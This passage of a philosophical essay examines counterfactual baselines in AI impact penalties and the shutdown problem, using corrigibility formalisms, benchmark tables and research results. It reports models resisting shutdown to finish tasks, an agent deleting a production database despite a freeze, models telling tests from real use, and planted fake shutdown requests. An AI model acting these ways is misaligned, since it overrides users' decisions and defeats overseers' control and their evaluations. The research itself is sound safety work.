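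The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. However, this baseline causes a different problem in a second gridworld, where a vase is travelling along a belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent can therefore do best by taking the vase off, collecting the reward, and putting the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting.

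Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed the stepwise inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its *last* action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the agent has no reason to put it back. But this baseline misses delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on the belt does no damage at that step, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. So Krakovna and colleagues compare two predicted futures, one starting from the agent's action and the other from inaction. In both, the agent does nothing from then on. The vase breaks only in the future where the agent put it on the belt.

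### Measuring the deviation

A simple measure of deviation is how hard it would be for the agent to get back to the baseline. But breaking one vase already makes that impossible, so the agent could break a hundred more for no extra penalty. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max{R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0}.

The sum runs over every state x in S, the set of all states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the undiscounted version, in a world without chance, R is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. In the discounted version, R is lower when the route takes longer. The penalty is therefore the average loss of reachability across all states, compared with the baseline.

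Turner's attainable utility measure is similar but uses a set of reward functions instead of states. It measures how much the agent's best possible score on each function has changed, and in its usual form it counts both gains and losses.

A third gridworld tests whether a measure notices how much damage the agent does. A box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take the shortest path and push the box into a corner, where it will be stuck, or take a slightly longer path and push it somewhere less final. These were the results for relative reachability:

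| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | interferes | passes | passes |
| Inaction | passes | offsets if discounted, passes if not | passes |
| Stepwise inaction | passes | passes | passes |

The undiscounted version passed the vase test with the inaction baseline because taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the agent incurred no penalty that it could offset. Attainable utility also passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline. The simple unreachability measure failed the box test with every baseline. It passed the sushi test with the starting state as the baseline, but only because the agent could not return to that state whatever it did, so the penalty was always the same.

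These tests show that some penalties create bad incentives, but they are much weaker evidence that any penalty makes a machine safe. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.98 in the vase world and 0.8 in the sushi world, so most of the bad behaviour there came from the penalties. The experimenters also chose β for each penalty in each world based on how well the agent did by the designer's true standards, and a designer who could already measure that wouldn't need an impact penalty.

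Krakovna and colleagues don't claim to have a complete solution, and they describe a case where the stepwise baseline fails. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. The crash would have spilt any coffee in the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) conclude that the baseline should be a policy known to be safe, and that nobody has a general way to find one for tasks like driving.

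### Recent work

Researchers still use the stepwise baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) applies it to futures that an agent predicts before it acts, and penalises only changes for the worse.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends attainable utility to agents that can't observe the whole state of the world. Such an agent assigns a probability to each state it might be in, and its penalty depends on how far an action shifts the average value of several test functions. In the one-step version, doing nothing appears only in the penalty calculation and isn't an option for the agent. Nayebi stipulates that doing nothing leaves the world unchanged, so the baseline is what the agent believes before it acts, which is an actual fact about the agent. But the agent can still be penalized for changes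 it didn't cause, as with the starting-state baseline. If a customer ate some sushi during that step, and one of the test functions concerned the sushi, the agent would lose points.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that attainable utility and a related method protect the agent's *own* options. A broken vase counts because the agent can't restore it, whether or not anyone cared about it. The paper instead proposes constraining harm to others first, and letting the system pursue its objective only within that constraint.

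AI agents that work on people's computers have made the problem more practical. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a case where an agent made by Replit deleted a founder's production database without permission, despite an explicit freeze. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a file system that stores snapshots, shows the agent what each command has changed and lets it undo those changes. In tests on 11 tasks where a routine command did hidden damage, no agent reliably prevented the damage without the system. With it, Claude noticed in one task that a command had deleted one file and overwritten another, and restored both. In another task it mistook changes to two settings files for expected fixes, but the system still held the changes back for the user to review.

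A snapshot is an actual earlier state, so comparing the files with it doesn't require a counterfactual. This works because files mostly stay the same unless somebody changes them. The sushi problem could return if several people were editing the same files, because restoring a snapshot could wipe out their work too.

### A baseline that comes from a model

Outside such special cases, designers want to know what would have happened without the agent. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) distinguish two versions of this question. The first is what the world would be like if the agent had never acted, which requires counterfactual reasoning because the agent has acted. The second is what will happen if the agent stops acting now, which requires only reasoning about causes because it can still stop. As with the wheel of fortune, the question is easier for someone who denies modal facts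 to answer before the choice than after it.

Even the counterfactual version of an impact penalty doesn't depend on modal facts. Krakovna and colleagues obtained their baselines from "a perfect environment model", which predicts exactly what the gridworld will do. In their experiments, "the vase would have broken" means that the vase breaks when the model runs from the start with the agent idle. Outside a gridworld, the agent has to use a learned model, but the calculation is the same. This is the model-relative reading of the counterfactual, so van Fraassen could write, run and recommend such a program without changing his views on modality.

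The word "reachable" is modal too, and the experiments handled it differently. The agent at first treated every state as unreachable from every other, and it counted a route as available only after it had taken each step along it. This is close to the actual-trials reading of "can". An agent could therefore brick up a room it had never entered without being penalized.

### Choosing what to hold fixed

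Offsetting was a fault in the vase world, but it is what we want in an example that Lindner and colleagues repeat from Krakovna's later work. A robot opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. With the stepwise baseline, the robot is penalized as soon as it opens the door, because the vase falls in the predicted future where the robot does nothing more. Closing the door doesn't remove any of that penalty, so the robot has no reason to close it. With the inaction baseline, the robot would close the door, since the vase would have been safe if the robot had never moved.

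This doesn't show that there are no modal facts. One baseline is how the world would be if the agent had never acted, and the other is how it would be if the agent had skipped its last action. A realist can hold that there are facts about both and that the designer has to choose which to use.

A designer who has chosen a question still has to decide what to hold fixed in answering it. Suppose a shop assistant stands beside the conveyor belt. She usually catches vases before they fall, but today she stands still because the robot is dealing with them. If the robot had done nothing, would the vase have broken? It would have if we hold fixed that she stood still, but not if we hold fixed her habits. A realist may say the second answer is obviously correct, since she stood still only because of the robot. That is the better answer for a designer who wants the robot to be no worse than the assistant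 it takes over from. But if the shop is about to dismiss her, a designer who wants to know what the robot will contribute next month should leave her out of the model.

So the designer's purpose determines the baseline, and given that purpose, facts can show that he has chosen the wrong baseline. If he wants customers to eat in peace, using the starting state is a mistake, whatever he believes about modality. But facts about belts and vases don't make any one purpose correct. Lindner and colleagues suggest the more systematic method of drawing a causal graph of the task. The agent should not undo the effects of reaching its goal, such as the vase's survival, but may undo other changes, such as the open door. This is sensible, but somebody must still specify the goal, and the graph is another model.

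How we measure deviation also depends on our purposes. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If deviation were measured by the mass displaced, killing everybody would be a trivial change in comparison. Nobody would use that measure, but only because people care more about human lives than about orbits.

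### Two models of the same belt

If the criterion depends on a model, changing the model can change the criterion's verdicts, even if the old and new models match on everything the agent has ever done.

A robot's task is to clear a conveyor belt that carries one vase. In its many past runs, the vase stayed intact when the robot lifted it off and broke beyond repair when the robot knocked it off. The robot has never just waited, so it has never seen what happens at the end of the belt. On the *barrier model*, a barrier there stops the vase safely. On the *drop model*, the vase falls and breaks. Both models fit every transition the robot has produced.

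They also agree about reachability. From "intact" the robot can reach both states, since it can always break the vase. From "broken" it can reach only "broken". Now the robot knocks the vase off. On the barrier model the baseline is "intact", and the two terms of the sum, for "intact" and then "broken", give

d = ½ × [(1 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.5.

On the drop model the baseline is "broken", and

d = ½ × [(0 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0.

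Lifting the vase off incurs no penalty on either model. Suppose knocking it off earns 10 points, lifting it off earns 9 because it takes longer, and β is 4. On the barrier model, knocking it off scores 10 − 4 × 0.5 = 8 after the penalty, so the robot lifts it off. On the drop model, knocking it off still scores 10, so the robot does that instead.

Suppose the robot starts with the barrier model and later replaces it with the drop model, perhaps because the drop model is simpler or predicts other machinery better. It will then begin to smash vases. Any vase it smashed earlier, at a penalty of 0.5, now carries no penalty under its current model, although the vase is just as broken. The robot's values are the same as before in the sense that the formula and the weight are still what the designer wrote, but they no longer protect the vase.

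The robot's best score is 9 on the barrier model and 10 on the drop model, so a training process that adjusts the model to raise the score will favour the drop model. Nothing in the robot's history is evidence against that model. Naiff and Goel say in a footnote that they assume the agent doesn't tamper with its own model of the world. A designer would need to make sure of that and train the model only on how well it predicts.

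### Values defined in an abandoned model

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied a more drastic version of this problem. A programmer defines an agent's goal in terms of the agent's model of the world, and the agent later adopts a better model in which the goal may have no clear meaning. One of his examples is an agent that has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmer defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, and its new model may not mention atoms at all.

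De Blanc's solution is to find a map φ from the states of the new model to those of the old one, and a map back. The agent can then value a new state by translating it into the old model and applying the old values. If we translate a state into the old model, predict the result of an action there and translate back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts. The same should hold with the models swapped. He requires this for every action, and also requires the models to agree about what the agent will observe.

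He tested the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor it believes has four squares. The agent then discovers that there are five. The best translation his program found in ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the middle square almost evenly between the old corridor's two inner squares. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

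In the conveyor belt case, both models contain the same two states, so translating "intact" as "intact" and "broken" as "broken" preserves everything the robot has seen. But the models still disagree about what happens if the robot waits. By de Blanc's measure that mismatch is infinite, since one model is certain of an outcome that the other rules out. His method would therefore have to blur "intact" and "broken" together a little, which the designer wouldn't want. If waiting isn't an available action, as in Nayebi's one-step game, the translation is perfect and the method detects no difference between the models, even though the penalty for smashing the vase is 0.5 under one and zero under the other.

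A perfect translation of states can't preserve the penalty, because the penalty also depends on what the model predicts would happen if the robot did nothing. A designer could preserve the old penalties by making the robot always calculate baselines with the barrier model, whatever model it uses for everything else. But then the robot couldn't correct its baselines if the barrier model were wrong. If the belt really does drop vases, the robot would keep treating the breakage as its own fault.

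### Letting the robot wait

The simplest way to choose between the two models is to switch the robot off and watch the belt. One run is enough if the belt always does the same thing. An agent that sometimes does nothing can test its predictions about inaction as it tests its other predictions, so a designer who uses an impact penalty should probably make the agent do nothing occasionally. This actual-trials reading works well here, but it is less useful for a car on a motorway, where no one can safely try doing nothing and designers have to rely on simulations or on what they know about cars.

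Trials don't settle what would have happened on a particular occasion if chance is involved. Suppose the barrier is faulty and stops half the vases. After a thousand idle runs, the robot will have a good estimate of that rate. But if the robot knocked a vase off the belt, no other run can show whether *that* vase would have survived.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, show how wide this gap can be. In one of their small examples, a system starts in state 0 and moves to state 1. They ask where it would have gone if it had started in state 1. The ordinary probabilities from that state are known to be exactly 0.4 for moving to state 0 and 0.6 for moving to state 2. But across all the causal models that fit those probabilities and the observed move, the counterfactual probability of each result ranges from 0 to 1. One popular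 model gives 0.35 and 0.65. Two extra assumptions narrow the ranges to exactly 0.4 and 0.6. One is roughly that an outcome that could have happened but didn't shouldn't become more likely in the counterfactual case. This assumption is reasonable, but no trial can test it because it concerns single occasions. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) extends the method to cases where the ordinary probabilities are uncertain too.

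For Tuesday's vase the gap doesn't matter much. The robot certainly broke it, and the baseline is "intact" with probability one half, so the expected penalty is

½ × 0.5 + ½ × 0 = 0.25.

The robot can use this figure to decide what to do next time without knowing which half this vase belonged to.

It matters more if the outcome of the robot's action is also a matter of chance. Suppose the robot can nudge the vase, and a nudged vase also breaks half the time. The formula gives a penalty of 0.5 whenever a nudged vase breaks but would have survived if left alone. As with the harm of the strong drug, the known rates don't determine how often that happens, so the expected penalty could be anything from 0 to ½ × 0.5 = 0.25.

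The penalty needs no counterfactual if we average the reachability of each state before comparing, instead of comparing first and then averaging. The robot can still have an intact vase half the time after a nudge and half the time after waiting, so the penalty is 0. Nayebi's penalty takes the averages first, although he gives other reasons for its design. Lindner and colleagues, following Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein, recommend comparing probabilities because of chaos. In a world where small movements eventually alter the weather, any action makes the future differ from one particular baseline future in countless ways, so a strong penalty would stop the agent from acting at all. Comparing the probabilities of outcomes removes most of these differences. Someone who denies modal facts has an extra reason to prefer this version, because trials can check everything in it.

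### Real vases and modelled ones

A realist may feel that this misses the point of an impact penalty. De Blanc found it unsatisfactory to give an agent no goal except to maximise a reward signal because, he wrote, builders "care about the changes to the environment that the agent will effect", and any signal is only a proxy for those changes. The realist can say the same about a penalty that a machine calculates from its model. A thermometer's reading depends on the thermometer, but people look at it because they want to know the temperature. Likewise, designers want the robot to have little *real* impact, and they use a model only because they have no better way to estimate it.

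Van Fraassen can agree with much of this. A smashed vase, a hungry customer and a missing database are all actual, and a designer can dislike them without any theory of counterfactuals. The robot that adopts the drop model breaks real vases, so the designer has reason to correct it. If there is a barrier at the end of the belt, she can go and look at it. Van Fraassen can also agree that a model may be wrong about inaction, since what happens when the robot does nothing can differ from what the model predicts.

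But real impact, in the realist's sense, is a difference between what happened and what would have happened, and only what happened is actual. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes the baseline in this literature as a reference point for measuring impact and constraining behaviour, not as a standard of good performance. Van Fraassen can accept a reference point that somebody chooses for a purpose, but he can't accept that there was a correct one for the model to match in the case of Tuesday's vase, with the faulty barrier. The comparison with the thermometer also fails there, because we can check a thermometer against other thermometers or melting ice, and there is nothing to check Tuesday's baseline against.

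A designer loses very little by agreeing with van Fraassen about Tuesday, because the fact he denies couldn't have helped her build a better robot. The risk comes from models that nobody has tested on inaction, and it is the same whether or not she believes in modal facts. One precaution is to apply the largest penalty that any model consistent with the record would give. The robot would then receive a penalty of 0.5 for knocking the vase off, and would go on lifting it until somebody had watched the belt run. But for almost any action the robot hasn't tried, some consistent model will predict a disaster, so a robot that uses all of them will never try anything new. The designer therefore has to decide which of the consistent models to use.

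## The shutdown button: being stopped as a hypothetical case

The robot at the conveyor belt lost points based on a comparison with what would happen if it did nothing. Its designer may also want to switch it off, so she needs to know whether it would stop if she told it to. A machine that plans ahead in pursuit of a goal will usually achieve less of that goal if it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent this.

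In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it. It tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, and doesn't try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the fault. When it changes itself or builds other systems, it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it.

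A designer can write a hypothetical press of the shutdown button into an agent's goals, so that the agent uses it in its calculations. People can also use "it would stop if we told it to" as a standard for a system that already exists, whatever its goals are. Someone who denies modal facts can accept the calculation fairly easily but has more trouble accepting the standard.

### Compensating the agent for a press

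In *Utility indifference*, Stuart Armstrong (2010) imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against people. The AI has a reason to seize the detonator first. But if it didn't care whether the explosives went off, it would have no reason to spend effort on them. Armstrong proposes adjusting the AI's utilities so that it expects equal value either way. Its makers can do this without understanding everything else it values.

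Soares and his co-authors, who include Armstrong, put this idea into a model with three steps. The agent takes an action a, the programmers either press the button or don't, and the agent then takes a final action. U_N measures how well it does its normal task, and U_S rewards it for shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is U_N. If somebody does, it is U_S + f(a), where

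f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a].

E stands for the agent's expectation, and the vertical bar means "given that". The compensating term f is what the agent expects from its normal task when nobody presses the button, minus what it expects from shutting down when somebody does.

Suppose the agent expects 10 from its task and 2 from shutting down, and a press has probability one half. At a cost of 1 unit of its task, it can reduce that probability to one in ten. Without the compensating term, leaving the button alone is worth

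½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6,

and interfering is worth

0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3,

so the agent interferes. With the term, f is 8 if it leaves the button alone and 7 if it interferes. The two options are then worth

½ × 10 + ½ × (2 + 8) = 10 and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (2 + 7) = 9,

so it leaves the button alone. If somebody does press the button, the agent still shuts down, because its last action can't change f and U_S rewards only shutting down. A large fixed bonus for shutting down wouldn't work as well, because the agent might then behave alarmingly to get people to press the button.

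### Learning of a press and supposing one

The formula has a fault, which Soares and colleagues show with a coin. The agent gets 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5. But it could also build a small mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, nobody and nothing presses the button unless the coin lands heads, so

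E[U_N | no press; arm] = 10.

The compensating term makes the other case worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm does not affect the coin.

This happens because the formula conditions on there being no press. To condition on an event is to treat it as news and to believe whatever it is evidence for, and with the arm in place, the absence of a press is evidence of heads. To suppose an event by intervention is to imagine something from outside setting the button, while everything that doesn't depend on the button stays as it was. The coin doesn't depend on the button, so heads keeps its probability of one half. Writing "do" for an intervention,

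E[U_N | do(no press); arm] = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5.

The same is true of a button press. An agent that has built the arm can conclude that the coin landed tails if it *learns* that the button is down, but can conclude nothing about the coin if it only *supposes* this by intervention. In van Fraassen's terms, the intervention holds the probabilities for the coin fixed, while conditioning lets them vary.

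Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem, but they leave the details for later. Using interventions in f alone isn't enough, because the agent would get 10 on heads and, thanks to the compensation, 5 on tails. The arm would then be worth 7.5 and watching still only 5. The agent has to evaluate the whole action by intervention. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a method of this kind called causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. In a simple version, the agent works out its normal utility with the button set to "not pressed" and its shutdown utility with the button set to "pressed", and averages the two. The arm improves neither figure, so even a trivial drawback is reason not to build it.

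Causal indifference also deals with a worse fault. Suppose the agent is writing software for building machinery, and the machinery would work slightly better if it ignored the button. Ignoring the button raises the value of the task from 10 to 11, but if there is a press, U_S falls from 0 to −1,000 because the machinery keeps running. With the original formula, f grows to cancel the whole loss, so the agent gets 11 either way and builds machinery that ignores the button. With causal indifference and equal weights, ignoring the button is worth

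½ × 11 + ½ × (−1,000) = −494.5,

and obeying it is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. However, Carey and Everitt point out that causal indifference gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed, so they may not know when to press.

### The agent's own expectations

None of this requires modal facts, because the expectations in both methods come from the agent's own model. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) says that if this model differs from the true one, the designer must use the agent's. Suppose the agent expects 10 from its task, but a better-informed designer knows the right figure is 6. If she gives it 6 as compensation when the button is pressed, it will still prefer not to be switched off, so she has to offer 10 to make it indifferent. Even if there is a modal fact about how well the agent would have done without a press, putting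 that fact into the formula would stop the method from working.

The original method has trouble when the agent becomes certain that nobody will press the button. The agent then has to calculate what to expect given an event of probability zero, which means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong suggests tying the event to a quantum measurement so that its probability stays fixed. An intervention avoids the problem because a model can predict what follows from setting the button even if it assigns zero probability to a press.

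Armstrong and O'Rourke also give an example in which a counterfactual in a reward stands for an ordinary property. A robot at a concert is meant to hand out wristbands to adults and later serve drinks to anyone who wears one. It is rewarded for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, so it gives everybody a wristband. The designers could instead make the reward depend on whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot always checked ID. In their model, this is true of exactly the customers who are old enough to drink, so the robot is rewarded for serving adults.

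A shutdown button can't work like this, because people want their actual decision to control the machine. For such cases Armstrong and O'Rourke have another method, which replaces the counterfactual with a small number of actual trials. In the concert example, a human checks the ID of about one in a hundred customers, chosen at random, and the robot's reward for drinks depends only on those customers. The robot can't control who they will be, so it does best by treating everyone correctly.

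An agent might also just care about doing what people ask. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of his dog, who will drop something it wants to eat when told to. Thorstad is answering a theorem by Elliott Thornley, who shows that, on certain assumptions, an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed whenever it expects to do better by staying on. One assumption is that the agent doesn't care for its own sake whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad replies that a request can change what the agent expects, since it is a sign that something has gone wrong, and that an agent may also care about respecting the request. This is a fair reply for agents like the dog, but developers still need to find out whether a given machine is one of them. They train a language model rather than writing a utility function into it, so they have to judge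 how it would behave.

### A button that nobody presses

Carey and Everitt define obedience as

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

H = 0 means that a human asks for a shutdown, and S = 0 means that the system has shut down, along with any other systems it has set running. They also define a weaker property, which they call obedience on distribution:

P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0.

This says only that the system never carries on after receiving a request to stop. Any system has this property if nobody ever makes a request, just as the microbes on the sea floor counted as observable on a careless reading of "if". A system can also prevent requests itself. In Carey and Everitt's example, a chatbot trained to keep people talking can shape the conversation so that its user never asks it to stop.

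One of Carey and Everitt's results suggests that the actual requests matter most, even though the standard seems to need the intervention, and with it all the requests that nobody makes. They prove that an obedient system won't leave its user worse off on average if the user is also vigilant and the system is also cautious. A vigilant user asks for a shutdown whenever she would expect to do better with the system off. A system is cautious if shutting it down wouldn't be expected to cause harm. The proof uses obedience only in situations that may actually arise and in which the user does ask, so the weaker property would be enough, because a vigilant user makes every request that matters to the result.

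This helps someone who denies modal facts, since she can worry about whether people will actually ask for a shutdown in time rather than about requests they never make. She still needs a model to estimate the probabilities and to compare leaving the system on with shutting it down. Real users also aren't perfectly vigilant, especially when the system is good at reassuring them.

### What the tests found

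A shutdown test makes the request and records what happens. A recent example, *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), took recordings of software agents at work, inserted a shutdown request at some point, and asked seven language models to continue from there. The recordings came from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and from SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. With 50 recordings from each source, six kinds of request and ten points of interruption, the experiment had 63,000 trials.

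An agent has good reason to ignore a stranger who tells it to stop, so the experimenters gave each model a way to check that a request came from its authorised operator. They also ran a smaller experiment without this check, and another in which they planted a fake request in a file or database the agent had to read, and the correct response was to keep working. The first four columns below show the percentage of genuine requests that each model failed to comply with.

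| | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no check | Stopped by a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 | 12 of 32 |
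| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0 | 23.0 | 1 of 32 |

The rates vary so much with the conditions that no single number describes how likely a model is to stop. Fable 5 almost always complied when it could check the request. When it couldn't, it carried on in nearly a quarter of the Terminal-Bench trials, but fake requests also rarely stopped it. Uncertainty about who was asking doesn't explain every failure, because about 61 per cent of the failures in the SWE-chat trials came after the model had checked the request and found it genuine. Some models said they wanted to finish their work first, but Biyani and colleagues don't treat a stated reason as proof of the real one.

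They also say that they recorded whether a model replied that it would stop, but didn't check whether anything stayed switched off. An agent that talked its operator out of ever asking it to stop would count as fully compliant, like Carey and Everitt's chatbot.

GPT-5.6-Sol complied in all 3,000 of its SWE-chat trials, but it might still fail occasionally. If the trials were independent, we could be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate in such trials was below 0.1 per cent. But they came from only 50 sessions. If the model always did the same thing throughout a session, there were effectively only 50 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 6 per cent. The right limit is probably between these two figures.

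An earlier test, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, found much higher rates of resistance and started an argument about what they meant. As Thorstad describes it, they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut the model down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the instructions told the models to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 per cent when the instructions said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

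Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that still clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in three leading models, even when they told the models that they would be wiped and replaced. One interpretation, close to the one Thorstad favours, is that the models had conflicting orders and put the maths first. He adds that the experiment covered a single task in which no serious harm was at stake, and that most of the resistance came from one model. But resisting shutdown to finish a task is what Soares and colleagues had expected and feared, since a system can do more of almost any task if it stays on. It is reassuring, though, that a clear instruction usually stops the resistance.

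The two sides agree about nearly everything that happened in the experiment but disagree about what the same models would do with other goals and less careful instructions. More trials can settle much of that disagreement.

### Telling a test from real use

A tester needs her trials to resemble the cases she cares about, but language models can often tell a test from real use. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), leading models do far better than chance when asked whether a transcript comes from a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six open models it examined distinguish tests from real use somewhere in their internal activity.

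It is less clear how much this affects behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes an experiment in which strengthening or weakening a model's awareness of being in a test changed its safety-related behaviour. The size and direction of the change depended on the model. In another experiment, adding or removing remarks about being in a test had at most a small effect on the answers. Counting such remarks may also be an unreliable measure of awareness, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

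Biyani and colleagues asked two other language models to estimate the probability that each of their transcripts came from a test. The benchmark transcripts averaged well over 0.9 even before the shutdown request. The SWE-chat transcripts averaged 0.43 before the request and 0.79 with it, which is close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave to a separate set of transcripts from real use. So the SWE-chat trials look fairly realistic, at least to these judges. But the request made them look much more like tests, and the judges may not respond to the same clues as the tested models.

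A system that stops only because it has recognised a test is like the mimics discussed in work on dispositions, because it passes without having the property being tested. Someone who denies that there are modal facts can still describe this problem, since "it stops in tests and carries on in real use" is a claim about two kinds of actual event. Someone can check it by sending shutdown requests to systems in real use at random times. Because the timing is random, the system can't influence whether a request comes, so these trials also meet the requirement of Carey and Everitt's "do". The trials interrupt some work, and they can't cover the emergencies people most fear, because nobody would create one to see what the system did.

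### An internal state, or a theory of the system

On the occurrent-property reading, the standard concerns something in the network that we could find without pressing the shutdown button. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) shows both the promise of this reading and a difficulty with it. Kaplan uses "disposition" for a model's stable tendencies, including its tendency to accept shutdown. He trained two small open models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers. He then asked the models about other matters, such as whether they would take more resources than a task needed or accept being stopped.

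One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers. Kaplan compared a version trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful with one trained only on correct advice. He couldn't detect a difference in their answers about resources when reasoning was switched on. With it off, the first version gave the acceptable answer about resources 30 percentage points less often and was about 10 points less likely to accept being stopped or modified. The network's measured internal activity also shifted steadily as the share of harmful advice grew.

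Kaplan concludes that the change was there all along and that reasoning kept it from showing in the answers. In one sense this must be right, because the same altered network produced both sets of answers. But he took the internal measurements with reasoning switched off, so it isn't surprising that they match the answers given in that setting. We don't have to decide which setting shows the model's real disposition. The internal measurement is useful because we can use it to anticipate bad answers that a test with reasoning on would miss, and Kaplan sensibly recommends testing both ways. His questions concern what a model says it would accept, and he didn't actually shut any model down. Anyone who wanted to certify a system from such a measurement would first have to show that it predicts how the system behaves when someone actually tries to stop it.

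The model-relative reading works best when the system can't decide whether to stop. Carey and Everitt's definitions allow for a command that overrides the system's decision, as when somebody pulls a robot's plug. "It would stop" then follows from the wiring and well-tested physics, provided the system hasn't started anything that runs elsewhere.

Nobody has a theory nearly as good for cases where stopping depends on what the network does. Thorstad discusses an argument by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about a system in a situation unlike any in its training. Suppose some set of goals fits the system's training and leads it to accept shutdown in the new situation. If we swap the value it places on being shut down with the value it places on some other state that it can keep returning to, the new goals fit the training equally well. A system with these goals will avoid shutdown, as long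 as it cares enough about the distant future. There may be many such states. If there are, and if all goals that fit the training are equally likely, most systems will resist shutdown in the new situation.

This is the same problem as with the two conveyor belts, where both models fitted everything the robot had done. Thorstad rejects the assumption that the goals are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal garden snakes won't steal an albino one just because she has never seen one, and he thinks modern systems generalise similarly. He is probably right that they don't pick at random among the goals that fit, but they don't always generalise as people expect. Kaplan cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training a model to write insecure code also made it say, in answer to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity. An accepted theory of how such systems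 generalise has to cover both kinds of case, and it will support only cautious predictions about new conditions.

Unlike a patient, a program can be rerun. A network's output depends on its weights, its input and the random numbers it uses to choose words. If an engineer has kept all of these from yesterday's session, she can insert a shutdown request at the point the session had reached at noon and run the network from there. If the input is exactly what it would have received, the network can't distinguish the rerun from a real session. If it agrees to stop, "it would have agreed to stop at noon yesterday" follows from recorded facts and arithmetic, and van Fraassen can accept it as readily as the sentence about the letter in the drawer. But she has to specify the wording of the request and the random numbers, and she can't rerun sessions that haven't happened yet.

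### What a certificate can claim

Suppose an engineer who denies modal facts has to certify that a system would stop if told to. She can report how often it stopped, under which conditions and settings, and how high the failure rate could be given the number of trials. She can add what she expects in similar conditions, the theory of such systems she relies on for that expectation, and which conditions nobody has tried. She can also write "it would stop if you told it to", as long as her readers know what she is holding fixed. In writing this, she permits them to infer that it will stop when they tell it to, and if they do, they will find out whether she was right.

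A realist can certify something stronger, that the system really has a disposition to stop. If this implies everything the engineer certified and something more, it can't be more probable than what the engineer certified. The realist's best reply, which Peirce made about the stone, is that nobody is entitled to expect the system to stop next time unless something real in it explains why it has stopped so reliably. Van Fraassen rejects that argument for stones and would reject it here too.

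Peirce's view helps little with this system, even for people who find it convincing. A disposition to stop would explain a perfect record, but so would a disposition to stop only in tests. To decide between them, the realist needs the same random requests in real use and internal measurements as the engineer. She may also be tempted to write "it has the disposition" without specifying the settings, and Kaplan's results show why that would be dangerous.

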